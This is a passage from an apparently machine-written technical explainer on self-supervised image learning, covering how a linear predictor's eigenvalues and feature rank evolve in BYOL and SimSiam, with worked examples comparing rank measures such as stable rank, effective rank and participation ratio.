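# How the eigenvalues of a linear predictor and the rank of its features change during self-supervised training

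## Self-prediction, collapse and the role of the linear predictor

Self-supervised learning trains a neural network on data without human labels. One family of methods does this by self-prediction. The network converts two altered versions of the same photograph into two lists of numbers, called features, and training adjusts it until a small extra network, the predictor, can compute one list from the other. A list of 256 numbers is a point in a 256-dimensional space, and much of the theory of these methods concerns how many of those dimensions the network ends up using.

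In the simplest version, the predictor is a single square matrix, called a linear predictor. Its eigenvalues show which directions of the feature space it passes on and which it suppresses. Several groups have tracked these eigenvalues through training.

### How BYOL and SimSiam train

Until 2020 most strong methods for images were contrastive. They pull together the features of two views of one image (a positive pair) and push apart the features of different images (a negative pair). Meta's *Demystifying a key self-supervised learning technique* (2021) illustrates this with colour and black-and-white versions of a cat photo as the positive pair and an unrelated photo of a mountain as the negative. Pushing negative pairs apart keeps the features spread out, but it usually requires very large batches or a stored set of negatives.

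In June 2020, Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020) at DeepMind introduced BYOL in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*, a method that trains without negative examples. Each training step makes two views of an image by random cropping, flipping, colour shifts and blurring. The online branch processes one view with an encoder (a ResNet-50, a standard image network, with 2,048 outputs), a projector that reduces these to 256 numbers, and the predictor, which maps 256 numbers to 256 numbers. The target branch processes the other view with an encoder and a projector of the same shape but with their own weights, and has no predictor. The loss is the squared distance between the predictor's output and the target branch's output, after scaling both to length one. The views then swap branches, and the two losses are added.

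Gradient descent changes only the online branch. This is the stop-gradient rule: when the computer works out how to change the weights, it treats the target branch's output as a fixed list of numbers. The target weights $\xi$ instead follow the online weights $\theta$ through an exponential moving average, or EMA:

$$\xi \leftarrow \tau\,\xi + (1-\tau)\,\theta .$$

In BYOL, $\tau$ starts at 0.996 and rises to 1, so early in training the target weights move about 0.4% of the way toward the online weights at each step. After training, BYOL keeps only the online encoder. A linear probe (a linear classifier trained on the frozen features) then reached 74.3% accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The same network trained with labels reached 76.5%.

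The idea came from an experiment in which Grill and colleagues trained a network to predict the outputs of a second network with fixed random weights. The random network's features gave 1.4% accuracy, while those of the network trained to predict its outputs gave 18.8%. This suggests using the better network as the next target and repeating the process, which the moving average does continuously.

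Five months later Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, removed the moving average. Their method, SimSiam, uses the same weights in both branches and keeps the predictor and the stop-gradient. It reached 67.7% accuracy after 100 epochs (passes through the data). *MJEPA* (2026), which learns from audio and video together, describes the predictor and stop-gradient as the common remedy for collapse in joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs). These models predict the features of a target view, often a masked part of the input, from the features of the rest.

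### Why a constant output minimises the loss

Suppose the encoder ignores its input and returns the same vector $c$ for every image. If the predictor maps $c$ to $c$, the squared error is zero, which is the minimum. This solution is called complete collapse, and its features are useless because they don't distinguish one image from another.

Chen and He removed the stop-gradient, changed nothing else, and showed that the outputs do collapse. The loss reached its minimum almost immediately, and accuracy dropped to 0.1%, which is chance level. They noted that a diverging run would also score at chance, so they also measured how much each output coordinate varied across images. This variation was zero without the stop-gradient. With the stop-gradient, it stayed near $1/\sqrt{d}$, the value expected for outputs spread evenly over a unit sphere in $d$ dimensions.

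Removing the predictor also reduced accuracy to 0.1%. In SimSiam, this happens because the stop-gradient then only halves the step size. The loss has two halves, each with the stop-gradient on the opposite view, and without a predictor their gradients add up to exactly half the gradient of the plain loss with no stop-gradient.

The role of the moving average was less clear at first. In BYOL's ablations, accuracy at 300 epochs fell from 72.5% to 0.2% without the predictor and to 0.3% without the moving-average target. The second result seems to conflict with SimSiam, which avoids collapse without a moving average. The outcome seems to depend on how well the predictor keeps up with changes in its input features. Without the moving average, Grill and colleagues reached 66.5% by raising the predictor's learning rate and 52.5% by recomputing the best linear predictor for each batch.

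Grill and colleagues also argued that a good predictor should help prevent collapse. If the predictor is optimal, the loss equals the variance that remains in the target features once the online features are known. Discarding information from the online features can never reduce this variance, so while the target stays fixed, moving the online encoder toward a constant output cannot lower the loss. They presented this as a hypothesis about stability, and it does not cover what happens as the target moves.

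Tian, Chen and Ganguli (2021), in *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs*, studied a model in which the encoder, target and predictor are all matrices. They proved that without a moving average, removing either the predictor or the stop-gradient drives the encoder's weights to zero. Ponce, Terver and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Perspectives on Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, used fewer assumptions to prove that the linear model always collapses when trained with neither a stop-gradient nor a moving average. They also confirmed the BYOL paper's conjecture that, in general, training with either one is not gradient descent on any smooth function. Such training also does not, in general, minimise the original prediction loss, so a low value of that loss cannot explain why these methods work.

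Stop-gradient does not remove the collapsed state either. Arbel, Terver and Ponce (2026), in *PEIRA*, analysed stop-gradient training with a regularised linear predictor that is always at its optimum, and found that all-zero features are still a stable resting point, so a network that starts close enough to zero will stay there. In the same setting, with very small training steps, they also found a quantity that never rises during training, and used it to prove that training settles at some resting point. This quantity is not the prediction loss, and training is not gradient descent on it.

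### Collapse along some dimensions only

Collapse can also be partial. In dimensional collapse, different images get different outputs, but the outputs occupy only a few of the available dimensions. In *On Feature Decorrelation in Self-Supervised Learning*, Hua, Wang and colleagues (2021) used a set-up with no predictor and only two output numbers, so that they could plot every image of CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) as a dot on a plane. With nothing to prevent collapse, the dots fell on one point, and a linear probe scored 28.56%. This was above the 10% expected from guessing because the probe reads the layer before the projector. When they forced each output number to have a fixed variance, the dots spread out along a line and accuracy rose to 69.52%. When they also removed the correlation between the two numbers, the dots spread across the plane and accuracy rose to 72.45%.

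The gap was wider with 128 output numbers, where features of fixed variance reached 70.85% and decorrelated ones reached 84.41%. Before decorrelation, the average correlation between two output numbers was 0.99, so all 128 were close to copies of a single number.

Dimensional collapse can also occur when training uses negative pairs. Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, trained SimCLR, a contrastive method, and found that its 128-dimensional outputs had no variance along several directions.

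### Eigenvalues, correlation and projection

To speak of variance along a direction one needs eigenvectors, and a two-by-two matrix is enough to show what they are. Take

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix $A$ maps the vector $(1,0)$ to $(2,1)$, which points in a different direction. It maps $(1,1)$ to $(3,3)$, which points in the same direction and is three times as long, and it leaves $(1,-1)$ unchanged. The vectors $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ are eigenvectors of $A$, and the factors by which $A$ stretches them, 3 and 1, are their eigenvalues. A symmetric matrix always has a full set of eigenvectors at right angles to one another, so it only stretches space by some factor along each of these axes.

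The feature correlation matrix applies this to a network's outputs. Write $z$ for the feature vector of one view. Then

$$C_z=\mathbb{E}\,zz^\top ,$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over all images and augmentations. For an eigenvector $v$ of length one, the eigenvalue equals the average of $(v^\top z)^2$, which is the energy of the features along $v$. If the matrix $A$ above were the correlation matrix of some two-number features, they would have energy 3 along the diagonal and 1 across it. Dimensional collapse shows up as eigenvalues at or near zero.

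Some authors, including Jing and colleagues, subtract the average feature first, which gives the covariance matrix. If complete collapse maps every image to the same non-zero vector, the covariance matrix is all zeros, but the correlation matrix still has one non-zero eigenvalue. The two matrices are equal when the features average to zero, as much of the theory assumes.

An orthogonal projection is a symmetric matrix $P$ with $P^2=P$. An example with the same eigenvectors as $A$ is

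$$P=\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The orthogonal projection $P$ onto the diagonal turns $(3,1)$ into $(2,2)$, keeping the part along the diagonal and deleting the rest. Applying $P$ again changes nothing, so $P^2=P$. If $Pv=\lambda v$ for a nonzero $v$, then $P^2v=\lambda^2v$, so $\lambda^2=\lambda$ and $\lambda$ is either zero or one. The number of eigenvalues equal to one is the number of dimensions that the projection keeps.

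### The best linear predictor

Now let the predictor be a matrix $W$, and let $z$ and $z_+$ be the features of two views of the same image. Leave out the scaling to length one, as Richemond, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *The Edge of Orthogonality*, do in their analysis; this and the switch to a linear predictor cost BYOL only a few points of accuracy. Let both branches share their weights, as in SimSiam. The loss is

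$$L(W)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,\|Wz-z_+\|^2=\tfrac12\Big(\operatorname{tr}(WC_zW^\top)-2\operatorname{tr}(WC_+)+\operatorname{tr}(C_z)\Big),\qquad C_+=\mathbb{E}\,zz_+^\top .$$

The trace, $\operatorname{tr}$, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. $C_z$ holds the correlations within one view and $C_+$ the correlations across two views. $C_+$ is symmetric, because both views come from the same random procedure and swapping them changes nothing on average. The derivative of the loss with respect to $W$ is $WC_z-C_+$, and setting it to zero gives

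$$W^*=C_+\,C_z^{-1}.$$

This is ordinary linear regression of one view's features on the other's. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2023) state it in this form in *Towards a Unified Theoretical Understanding of Non-Contrastive Learning via Rank Differential Mechanism*, assuming $C_z$ is invertible. With a moving-average target, $z_+$ comes from slightly older weights, and the same regression applies to the features of the two branches.

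To see what the eigenvalues of $W^*$ mean, split each feature vector into two parts, $z=m+e$. Here $m$ is the average feature of an image over all its possible augmentations and $e$ is the deviation that one particular augmentation causes. The second view of the same image has the same $m$ and an independent deviation $e_+$. Deviations average to zero, so every cross term disappears:

$$C_+=\mathbb{E}\,mm^\top,\qquad C_z=\mathbb{E}\,mm^\top+\mathbb{E}\,ee^\top .$$

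Across two views only the shared part survives, while a single view contains the shared part plus the augmentation variance. Suppose that $v$ is an eigenvector of both matrices, with shared energy $s$ and augmentation variance $a$ along it. Then $C_+v=s\,v$ and $C_zv=(s+a)\,v$, and therefore

$$W^*v=\frac{s}{s+a}\,v .$$

The eigenvalue of the best predictor along $v$ is the agreement ratio, the shared energy divided by the total energy. This ratio lies between zero and one because neither $s$ nor $a$ can be negative.

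The step depends on the two matrices having the same eigenvectors. Tian and colleagues obtain this by assuming that data and augmentation noise have the same variance in every direction, which is not true of real images. Zhuo and colleagues measured how closely the eigenvectors match in trained networks, on a scale where one means identical, and found 0.998 for SimSiam and 0.990 for BYOL on CIFAR-10, so assuming shared eigenvectors looks reasonable for these methods. If the eigenvectors did differ, the eigenvalues of $W^*$ would still lie between zero and one, but $W^*$ would no longer be symmetric and its eigenvectors would no longer be orthogonal.

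A ratio of the same form appears in *Drive vs. Decay*, a recent paper on JEPAs by De Melo Costa, Ahn and colleagues (2026). For each direction of the input data, they divide the covariance between the full and the masked input by the variance of the masked input, then multiply the result by a second factor that depends on the predictor. In their linear model, features grow out of the collapsed state along a direction only if this product exceeds one.

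### A worked example

Take features with three directions, shared variances of 9, 1 and 0.1, and an augmentation variance of 1 in each direction.

| Shared variance | Augmentation variance | Total | Agreement ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 10 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.09 |

If one view has the value 2 along each direction, the best prediction for the other view is 1.8 along the strong direction, 1.0 along the middle one and about 0.18 along the weak one. When an eigenvalue is near one, the two views nearly always agree along that direction, so the predictor can return the value almost unchanged. When it is near zero, the value in one view comes mostly from random cropping and colour changes. It is then almost no help in predicting the other view, and the best prediction is close to zero whatever the input.

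The ratio does not depend on the scale of the features. If the encoder multiplies its output along the weak direction by ten, both variances there grow a hundredfold and the ratio stays at 0.09. The loss, however, does depend on scale. With the best predictor in place, each direction contributes half its total energy times one minus the squared ratio, which adds up to about 2.2 in this example. Shrinking every feature by a factor of ten divides the loss by a hundred without changing any of the three ratios, so complete collapse is again a way to reduce the loss.

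Regularising the predictor, which means penalising large weights, makes the ratio depend on the size of the features too. It adds a constant $\eta$ to the denominator, giving $s/(s+a+\eta)$. Arbel and colleagues use this kind of predictor and describe it as a matrix of signal-to-noise ratios. With $\eta=0.1$, the weak direction has an eigenvalue of 0.083. If its features then shrink tenfold, the eigenvalue falls to 0.009, so the direction nearly drops out of the predictor even though the two views agree along it as well as before.

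A predictor trained by gradient descent may differ somewhat from $W^*$ at any given moment, so the regression formula is a reference point for interpreting it. Tian and colleagues put the regularised regression solution directly into BYOL, estimating the two correlation matrices with moving averages, and reached at best about 41% accuracy on STL-10, another small image dataset. Gradient descent on a linear predictor reached 74 to 75%.

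Tian and colleagues also observed that over 100 epochs of BYOL on STL-10, some eigenvalues of the feature correlation matrix grew while others shrank to zero. The predictor's eigenvalues showed a similar step between large values and values near zero. Two years later, Richemond and colleagues reported a sharper version of this pattern on ImageNet. When they rescaled the linear predictor so that its largest eigenvalue was one, its eigenvalues converged to either zero or one, which are the eigenvalues of an orthogonal projection. The share at one rose during training, so the predictor let through more dimensions. The regression formula alone does not produce only zeros and ones, since the same rescaling turns the example's 0.90, 0.50 and 0.09 into 1, 0.56 and 0.10.

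## How to measure how many feature dimensions are in use

During training, many of the predictor's eigenvalues lie between zero and one, as do the energies of the features, so it is hard to count the dimensions that the predictor lets through. Several formulas turn such a spectrum into a single number, and their results on the same matrix can differ by more than a factor of two.

### Why exact rank does not work

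The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values. A matrix turns a sphere of radius one into an ellipsoid, and the singular values $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$ are the ellipsoid's radii along its axes. For a symmetric matrix, they are the absolute values of the eigenvalues. A feature matrix $Z$ has one row for each of $N$ images and one column for each of $K$ dimensions. Its correlation matrix is $C_z=Z^\top Z/N$, so each eigenvalue of $C_z$ is a squared singular value of $Z$ divided by $N$.

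Computers usually store matrix entries to about seven significant digits, so a singular value that should be zero comes out as a tiny nonzero number. Exact rank counts it the same as the largest one. A 256-by-256 predictor with random starting weights has rank 256 before training. Rounding and gradient noise keep it there even if nearly all its singular values shrink toward zero, so a plot of exact rank would stay flat.

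The rank of a feature matrix is usually measured by counting the singular values above a threshold. *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023), which uses rank to compare self-supervised models without labels, gives a common rule that counts a singular value only if it exceeds the largest one times the length of the matrix's longer side times about $10^{-7}$. With 25,600 images, the cut-off is about 0.26% of the largest singular value. A tiny change in a singular value near the cut-off can therefore change the count by one.

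Across Garrido and colleagues' trained networks, the threshold rank had a correlation of 0.99 with the smoother measure they preferred. But when the images came from a dataset other than the training set, the smoother measure fell by around half while the threshold rank hardly changed. This is probably because some features are rarer in the new images, so their singular values shrink but stay above the cut-off.

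### Trace and stable rank

The trace of a predictor is the sum of its eigenvalues. For an orthogonal projection, the trace equals the number of dimensions that the projection keeps. For other matrices, it can differ from the number of dimensions in use. For example, doubling the predictor doubles the trace. Dividing the trace by the largest eigenvalue removes this dependence on scale, but a predictor with one eigenvalue at 1 and 126 at 0.5 still has a trace of 64, the same as a projection onto 64 dimensions.

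Stable rank divides the sum of the squared singular values by the largest squared singular value:

$$\operatorname{srank}(W)=\frac{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}.$$

The stable rank of an orthogonal projection equals its trace, and for the 127-direction example (taken as symmetric) it is 32.5. As *An Introduction to Matrix Concentration Inequalities* (2015) notes, the stable rank lies between 1 and the exact rank, and it varies continuously with the matrix, so rounding errors barely affect it. Rudelson and Vershynin call the same quantity numerical rank in *Sampling from large matrices*, where they show that a random sample of roughly $r\log r$ rows is enough to approximate a matrix of stable rank $r$.

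Because the stable rank uses squared singular values, small ones add little to it. One that is 0.3 times the largest adds only 0.09. The stable rank also depends heavily on the largest singular value. If 100 directions have singular value 1 and one more has 10, the stable rank is 2.

Trace and stable rank are more useful together than apart. For a symmetric predictor with no negative eigenvalues, rescaled so that its largest eigenvalue is one, the trace minus the stable rank is

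$$\sum_i\lambda_i(1-\lambda_i).$$

Every term is zero or positive, and the sum is zero only if every eigenvalue is zero or one, so the gap between the two curves tests whether the predictor is close to a projection. Richemond and colleagues plotted both curves for BYOL on ImageNet, and both rose during training.

Papers name these measures inconsistently. The stable rank of a feature matrix is the sum of the eigenvalues of $C_z$ divided by the largest. Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*, point out that this equals the metric NE Sum once the average feature is subtracted. *Covariance Kernels on Unordered Pair Spaces* (2026) calls the same ratio effective dimension. *Transformer Geometry Observatory TGO-I* (2026) instead applies the stable-rank formula to the covariance matrix itself, which squares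 the eigenvalues. For covariance eigenvalues of 1, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05, the stable rank of the features is 1.45 and that of the covariance matrix is 1.10.

### Effective rank and its two conventions

Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, wanted a rank that could take fractional values, because a quantity that jumps between whole numbers is hard to minimise. Their formula divides each eigenvalue by the total, treats the resulting shares as probabilities, and takes the exponential of their entropy:

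$$\operatorname{erank}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big),\qquad p_i=\frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j\lambda_j}.$$

If $k$ eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, each share is $1/k$, the entropy is $\log k$ and the effective rank is $k$. For an uneven spectrum, Del Giudice (2020) describes this kind of measure as the equivalent number of perpendicular dimensions with equal variance. In a two-dimensional example from *Isotropic Yet Undecodable* (2026), eigenvalues of 1.2 and 0.8 have an effective rank of 1.96, while 1.8 and 0.2 have 1.38, though the exact rank is two in both cases.

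Zhuo and colleagues apply this formula to the eigenvalues of the feature correlation matrix. Garrido and colleagues' RankMe applies it to the singular values of the feature matrix instead:

$$p_i=\frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j\sigma_j}.$$

RankMe computes the effective rank from singular values instead of eigenvalues, and adds a tiny constant to each singular value's share of the total. A singular value is proportional to the square root of the corresponding eigenvalue, and taking square roots makes a spectrum more even. For example, eigenvalues of 1.8 and 0.2 have shares of 0.9 and 0.1, but their square roots have shares of 0.75 and 0.25, which raises the effective rank from 1.38 to 1.75. Without the constant, RankMe is never lower than the eigenvalue version on the same features.

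Both versions are sensitive to the many small values in the tail of the spectrum. With 100 singular values of 1 and one of 10, RankMe is about 89 and the stable rank is 2, because the outlier accounts for only 9% of the sum of singular values but half of the sum of squares.

*LAYERSCOPE* (Arcos-Holzinger, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) computed two effective ranks for every layer of seven frozen video and multimodal models. One was RankMe, and the other used the squared singular values after subtracting the mean and giving each coordinate the same variance. Across 21 comparisons, layers selected using RankMe scored on average 1.43 percentage points below the best layer, and layers selected using the other measure scored 3.99 points below. Always taking the last layer scored 2.49 points below. Because the two measures also differed in centering and scaling, the comparison does not isolate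 the effect of squaring.

### Participation ratio

The participation ratio has the same aim and a simpler formula:

$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{\big(\sum_i\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

The ratio can be computed without finding the eigenvalues, because for the correlation matrix the numerator is the squared trace and the denominator is the sum of all squared entries. If $n$ eigenvalues are equal and one of them then shrinks, the ratio falls to between $n-1$ and $n$, as *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) explains.

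*Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) shows that the participation ratio never exceeds the effective rank of the same eigenvalues, and that the two are equal when all the nonzero eigenvalues are the same. The participation ratio is less sensitive to the tail because it squares the eigenvalues. Unlike stable rank, it does not measure every value relative to the largest. In the example with the outlier, the participation ratio of the singular values is 60.5.

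### The power-law exponent

The metric α-ReQ describes how fast the spectrum falls. It assumes that the sorted eigenvalues of the feature covariance follow a power law,

$$\lambda_i\propto i^{-\alpha},$$

and estimates $\alpha$ by fitting a straight line to $\log\lambda_i$ against $\log i$. A flat spectrum has $\alpha=0$ and a steep one a large $\alpha$. The metric's inventors argued that values near one are best.

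The fitted slope $\alpha$ depends on where the fit starts and stops. Arputharaj and colleagues fitted the eigenvalues from the 10th to the one at 90% of the feature dimension, and warned that this choice can bias the slope. The problem is severe for a step-shaped spectrum. Suppose 100 of 256 eigenvalues equal 1 and the others equal 0.001. A fit from the 10th to the 100th gives $\alpha=0$, while a fit from the 10th to the 230th gives about 3.8. Garrido and colleagues found that the power law fitted well on features without dimensional collapse but failed on collapsed ones, so α-ReQ is poorly suited to a predictor whose eigenvalues are separating into zeros and ones.

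Power laws are still useful for testing the other measures. Arputharaj and colleagues compared RankMe with NE Sum on artificial power-law spectra with 100 to 5,000 dimensions. Both measures were highest for a flat spectrum, but NE Sum fell much faster than RankMe as $\alpha$ rose from zero. Dividing by the number of dimensions did not make networks of different widths comparable when $\alpha$ was positive. With $\alpha=1$, NE Sum is $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots$, which is 5.2 for 100 dimensions and only 7.5 for 1,000.

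### The measures on two example spectra

For example, a symmetric predictor might have rescaled eigenvalues of 1, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05 early in training, and 1, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.1 late in training.

| Measure | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rank | 4 | 4 |
| Trace | 1.45 | 3.03 |
| Stable rank | 1.10 | 2.87 |
| Participation ratio | 1.91 | 3.20 |
| Effective rank | 2.42 | 3.34 |
| Effective rank of the squared eigenvalues | 1.42 | 3.06 |

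The late spectrum is close to that of a projection onto three dimensions, and every measure except exact rank is near three. In the early spectrum, three of the four eigenvalues are neither near one nor negligible, and the measures weight such values very differently. Together, these three add 0.45 to the trace but only 0.10 to the stable rank. In the effective rank, they make up 31% of the total but contribute 71% of the entropy, because entropy gives small shares more than proportional weight.

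The size of the reported growth therefore depends on the measure. Between the early and late spectra, the stable rank grows 2.6-fold and the effective rank 1.4-fold. If the same numbers were the singular values of a feature matrix, the effective-rank row would be RankMe and the last row the version based on the correlation matrix.

### A recipe for tracking the spectrum

1. Choose the matrix. The predictor's own weights need no data, and their spectrum shows which directions the predictor passes on. The projector output is what the loss compares across views, and the backbone features are what a linear probe uses. It is best to record all three separately. Garrido and colleagues computed RankMe on projector outputs, while Arputharaj and colleagues used backbone features because public model libraries typically leave out the projector. The curves can look quite different. Kakati (2026), in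 *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, trained small image encoders with a penalty that pushes the 16 projector outputs toward a standard normal distribution. The median RankMe of those outputs was above 15.9 at both checkpoints he compared, while that of the 96-dimensional backbone features was far below its maximum and rising.

2. Fix a set of images and reuse it at every checkpoint, so that changes in the curve come from the network. The number of images caps the rank: 256 images cannot show more than 256 directions in a 2,048-dimensional feature space, or 255 after subtracting the mean. Garrido and colleagues used 25,600 images and found that 10,000 gave more than 95% of the final value for 2,048 dimensions. Too few images also make equal eigenvalues look unequal. For Gaussian features with equal variance in 256 directions, the participation ratio is about 128 with 256 images, 233 with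 2,560 and 253 with 25,600. Noise of equal size in every direction has the opposite effect and raises the ratio. To remove both biases, *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) splits the sample into two halves and computes the ratio from the covariance between them.

3. Look for narrow layers upstream. When Garrido and colleagues put a projector with 8,192 outputs on a backbone with 2,048, some RankMe values exceeded 2,048. A nonlinear projector can bend a 2,048-dimensional surface so that it extends in more directions, but it cannot add information, so they counted every value above 2,048 as 2,048.

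4. Compute the feature spectrum both with and without the mean. Also record the share of the total energy that belongs to the mean, which is $\|\mathbb{E}z\|^2/\operatorname{tr}(C_z)$.

5. Rescale by the largest eigenvalue before using the trace or drawing a histogram. BYOL's loss scales the predictor's output to length one, so the overall size of the predictor has no effect on the loss. Stable rank, effective rank and participation ratio don't need this step, since they ignore scale anyway. Log the largest eigenvalue too. If a predictor with eigenvalues 1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9 changes only in that the first doubles, the rescaled trace falls from 3.7 to 2.35, although no direction has weakened. For features of length one, the trace of $C_z$ is always one and carries no information.

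6. Check whether the predictor is symmetric, for instance by dividing the size of $W-W^\top$ by the size of $W$. Gradient descent does not force symmetry. If the ratio is small, use the eigenvalues of $(W+W^\top)/2$. If it is not, the eigenvalues can be complex numbers, and the singular values give a safer measure of how strongly the predictor stretches each direction. Neither set is enough to identify a projection. The matrix $\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$ has both eigenvalues equal to one, but it is not a projection, and its singular values are 1.62 and 0.62. A quarter-turn rotation in the plane has both singular values equal to one and a trace of zero.

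7. Save the whole spectrum, which for BYOL's predictor is only 256 numbers per checkpoint. Anyone can then compute another measure later without repeating the training.

### How subtracting the mean can reverse a trend

The fourth step matters because a large mean adds one large eigenvalue to the correlation matrix. If the mean shrinks during training, the eigenvalues become more even and the effective rank rises, even if the differences between images stay the same.

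Suppose the mean lies along one of four directions, the features vary only along the other three, and we compute effective rank from the eigenvalues.

| Stage | Energy of the mean | Variance in the other three directions | Effective rank with the mean | Effective rank without the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 16 | 1, 1, 1 | 1.84 | 3.00 |
| Late | 2 | 2, 0.5, 0.5 | 3.30 | 2.38 |

If we leave the mean in, the number of dimensions in use appears to grow by almost 80%. If we subtract it, the number falls by a fifth, because one direction has gained variance while the other two have lost it. Using singular values instead, as RankMe does, changes the numbers, but the first still rises and the second still falls.

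Kakati's experiments contain milder cases. He compared an early and a final checkpoint in each of 13 training runs. RankMe on the backbone features rose in all 13, and in 11 after he subtracted the mean. The mean was the largest direction in the spectrum, and its share fell during training. This explains part of the rise, but in most runs not all of it.

Whether to subtract the mean from the features depends on the purpose of the measurement. A test for dimensional collapse should subtract it, because the mean does not help to distinguish one image from another. If a linear predictor has no separate constant term, it has to reproduce the mean, and its regression formula uses the correlation matrix with the mean included, so a comparison between its spectrum and the features' spectrum should keep the mean.

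## First view: the predictor is a projection onto a growing subspace

The trace and stable rank of BYOL's linear predictor both rise during training. Richemond and colleagues explain the rise by treating the predictor as an orthogonal projection. On their account, the predictor keeps only a few directions of the feature space early in training and deletes the rest. The subspace it keeps then grows until, at the end of training, the predictor is the identity matrix. The predictor and the moving average together keep the retained directions orthogonal to one another, which stops the features from collapsing.

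Like the earlier regression formula, their analysis simplifies the setup by using a linear predictor and not scaling the outputs to length one. When Grill and colleagues tested each change separately on ImageNet, the linear predictor lowered BYOL's accuracy from 72.5% to 71.5%, and leaving out the scaling lowered it to 67.4%.

### The loss with the best predictor in place

Take one batch of $b$ images. Let $Z$ be the online branch's feature matrix, with one row per image and one column for each of the $K$ features, and let $Z'$ be the target branch's matrix for the other views. In BYOL $b$ is 4,096 and $K$ is 256. Because images are rows here, the predictor $P$ multiplies from the right, so it is the transpose of the matrix $W$ used earlier. Regression on this batch gives

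$$P^*=(Z^\top Z)^{-1}Z^\top Z' .$$

Putting $P^*$ back into the prediction error gives

$$ZP^*-Z'=(H-I)\,Z',\qquad H=Z(Z^\top Z)^{-1}Z^\top .$$

The matrix $H$ is symmetric. In the product $HH$, the $Z^\top Z$ in the middle cancels against one of the inverses, which leaves $H$ again, so $H$ is an orthogonal projection. Each column of $Z'$ lists the values of one target feature across the batch. Multiplying by $H$ keeps the part of that list that some weighted sum of online features can reproduce, and multiplying by $I-H$ keeps the remainder. The loss is therefore

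$$L=\mathbb{E}\,\|(I-H)Z'\|_F^2 ,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of squared entries. It measures how much of the target lies outside the span of the online features. This is the content of Proposition 1.

The formula gives a reason for the stop-gradient. If gradients also flowed through $Z'$, the network could reduce the loss by removing from the target whatever the online features fail to predict. *The Content-Geometry Tradeoff in World Models* (2026) proves a similar result for linear encoders that predict the next moment's features from the present ones. Without the stop-gradient, the loss also penalises target variance that the predictor cannot explain. The stop-gradient makes the target's variance a constant during each update, so the encoder cannot reduce the loss by deleting unpredictable directions.

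The formula also splits the loss into two kinds of noise. Since $H$ leaves $Z$ unchanged, $(I-H)Z$ is zero, so subtracting $Z$ from the target doesn't change the loss. The difference between the target and $Z$ has two parts, one from the different augmentation and one from the target's older weights. Richemond and colleagues suggest that the second part is an extra source of gradient, which might explain why versions without a moving average score lower.

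With a fixed target, this loss depends only on the span of the online features. Replacing $Z$ with $ZM$, for any invertible matrix $M$, changes neither $H$ nor the loss. Shrinking the online features tenfold therefore does not lower the loss, which agrees with the BYOL paper's argument that discarding information cannot lower the loss while the target is fixed. But this also means that Proposition 1 does not explain why the spectrum takes one shape rather than another. Online features with energies of 10, 2 and 1.1 have the same loss as features with energies of 1, 1 and 1 if they span the same subspace.

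### The projection acts on images and the predictor acts on features

Richemond and colleagues state Proposition 1 as "The linear optimal predictor, batchwise, is an orthogonal projection." Their proof shows that $H$, a matrix with one row and one column per image, is a projection. The predictor $P^*$ instead has one row and one column per feature, and it need not be a projection. In BYOL, $H$ is 4,096 × 4,096 and $P^*$ is 256 × 256.

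One feature and three images are enough to see this. Let the online values be $(1,2,2)$ and the target values $(2,1,2)$. The best predictor is a single number, the sum of the products divided by the sum of the squared online values, which is $8/9\approx0.89$. A one-by-one projection must be 0 or 1, so this predictor isn't one. The matrix $H$ is

$$H=\frac19\begin{pmatrix}1&2&2\\2&4&4\\2&4&4\end{pmatrix},$$

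and it is a projection, with eigenvalues 1, 0 and 0. It maps the target values to the predictions $(0.89,\,1.78,\,1.78)$.

Statisticians call $H$ the hat matrix because it turns the observed outcomes $Y$ into the fitted outcomes $\hat Y$. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) describes each fitted value as a linear combination of the outcomes of all units, which here are the images in the batch. The hat matrix is a projection for any features, including those of an untrained network. Its trace equals the rank of the feature matrix, a standard result that *On the Asymptotics of Self-Supervised Pre-training* (2026) proves as a lemma. In BYOL, that rank is 256 throughout training unless some feature is an exact linear combination of others. The subspace of Proposition 1 therefore does not grow, and the rising curves cannot be measuring its dimension.

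When the two correlation matrices share their eigenvectors, the eigenvalues of $P^*$ are the agreement ratios $s/(s+a)$. A ratio equals 1 only when there is no augmentation variance ($a=0$) and 0 only when there is no shared energy ($s=0$). So the best predictor is a projection only if, along each direction, the two views agree perfectly or not at all. The predictor in the earlier example is not a projection, because applying it twice changes its eigenvalues from 0.90, 0.50 and 0.09 to 0.81, 0.25 and 0.008.

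If the eigenvectors differ, $P^*$ is not symmetric either. For

$$C_z=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad C_+=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix},$$

the best predictor is

$$W^*=C_+C_z^{-1}\approx\begin{pmatrix}0.67&-0.33\\-0.17&0.33\end{pmatrix},$$

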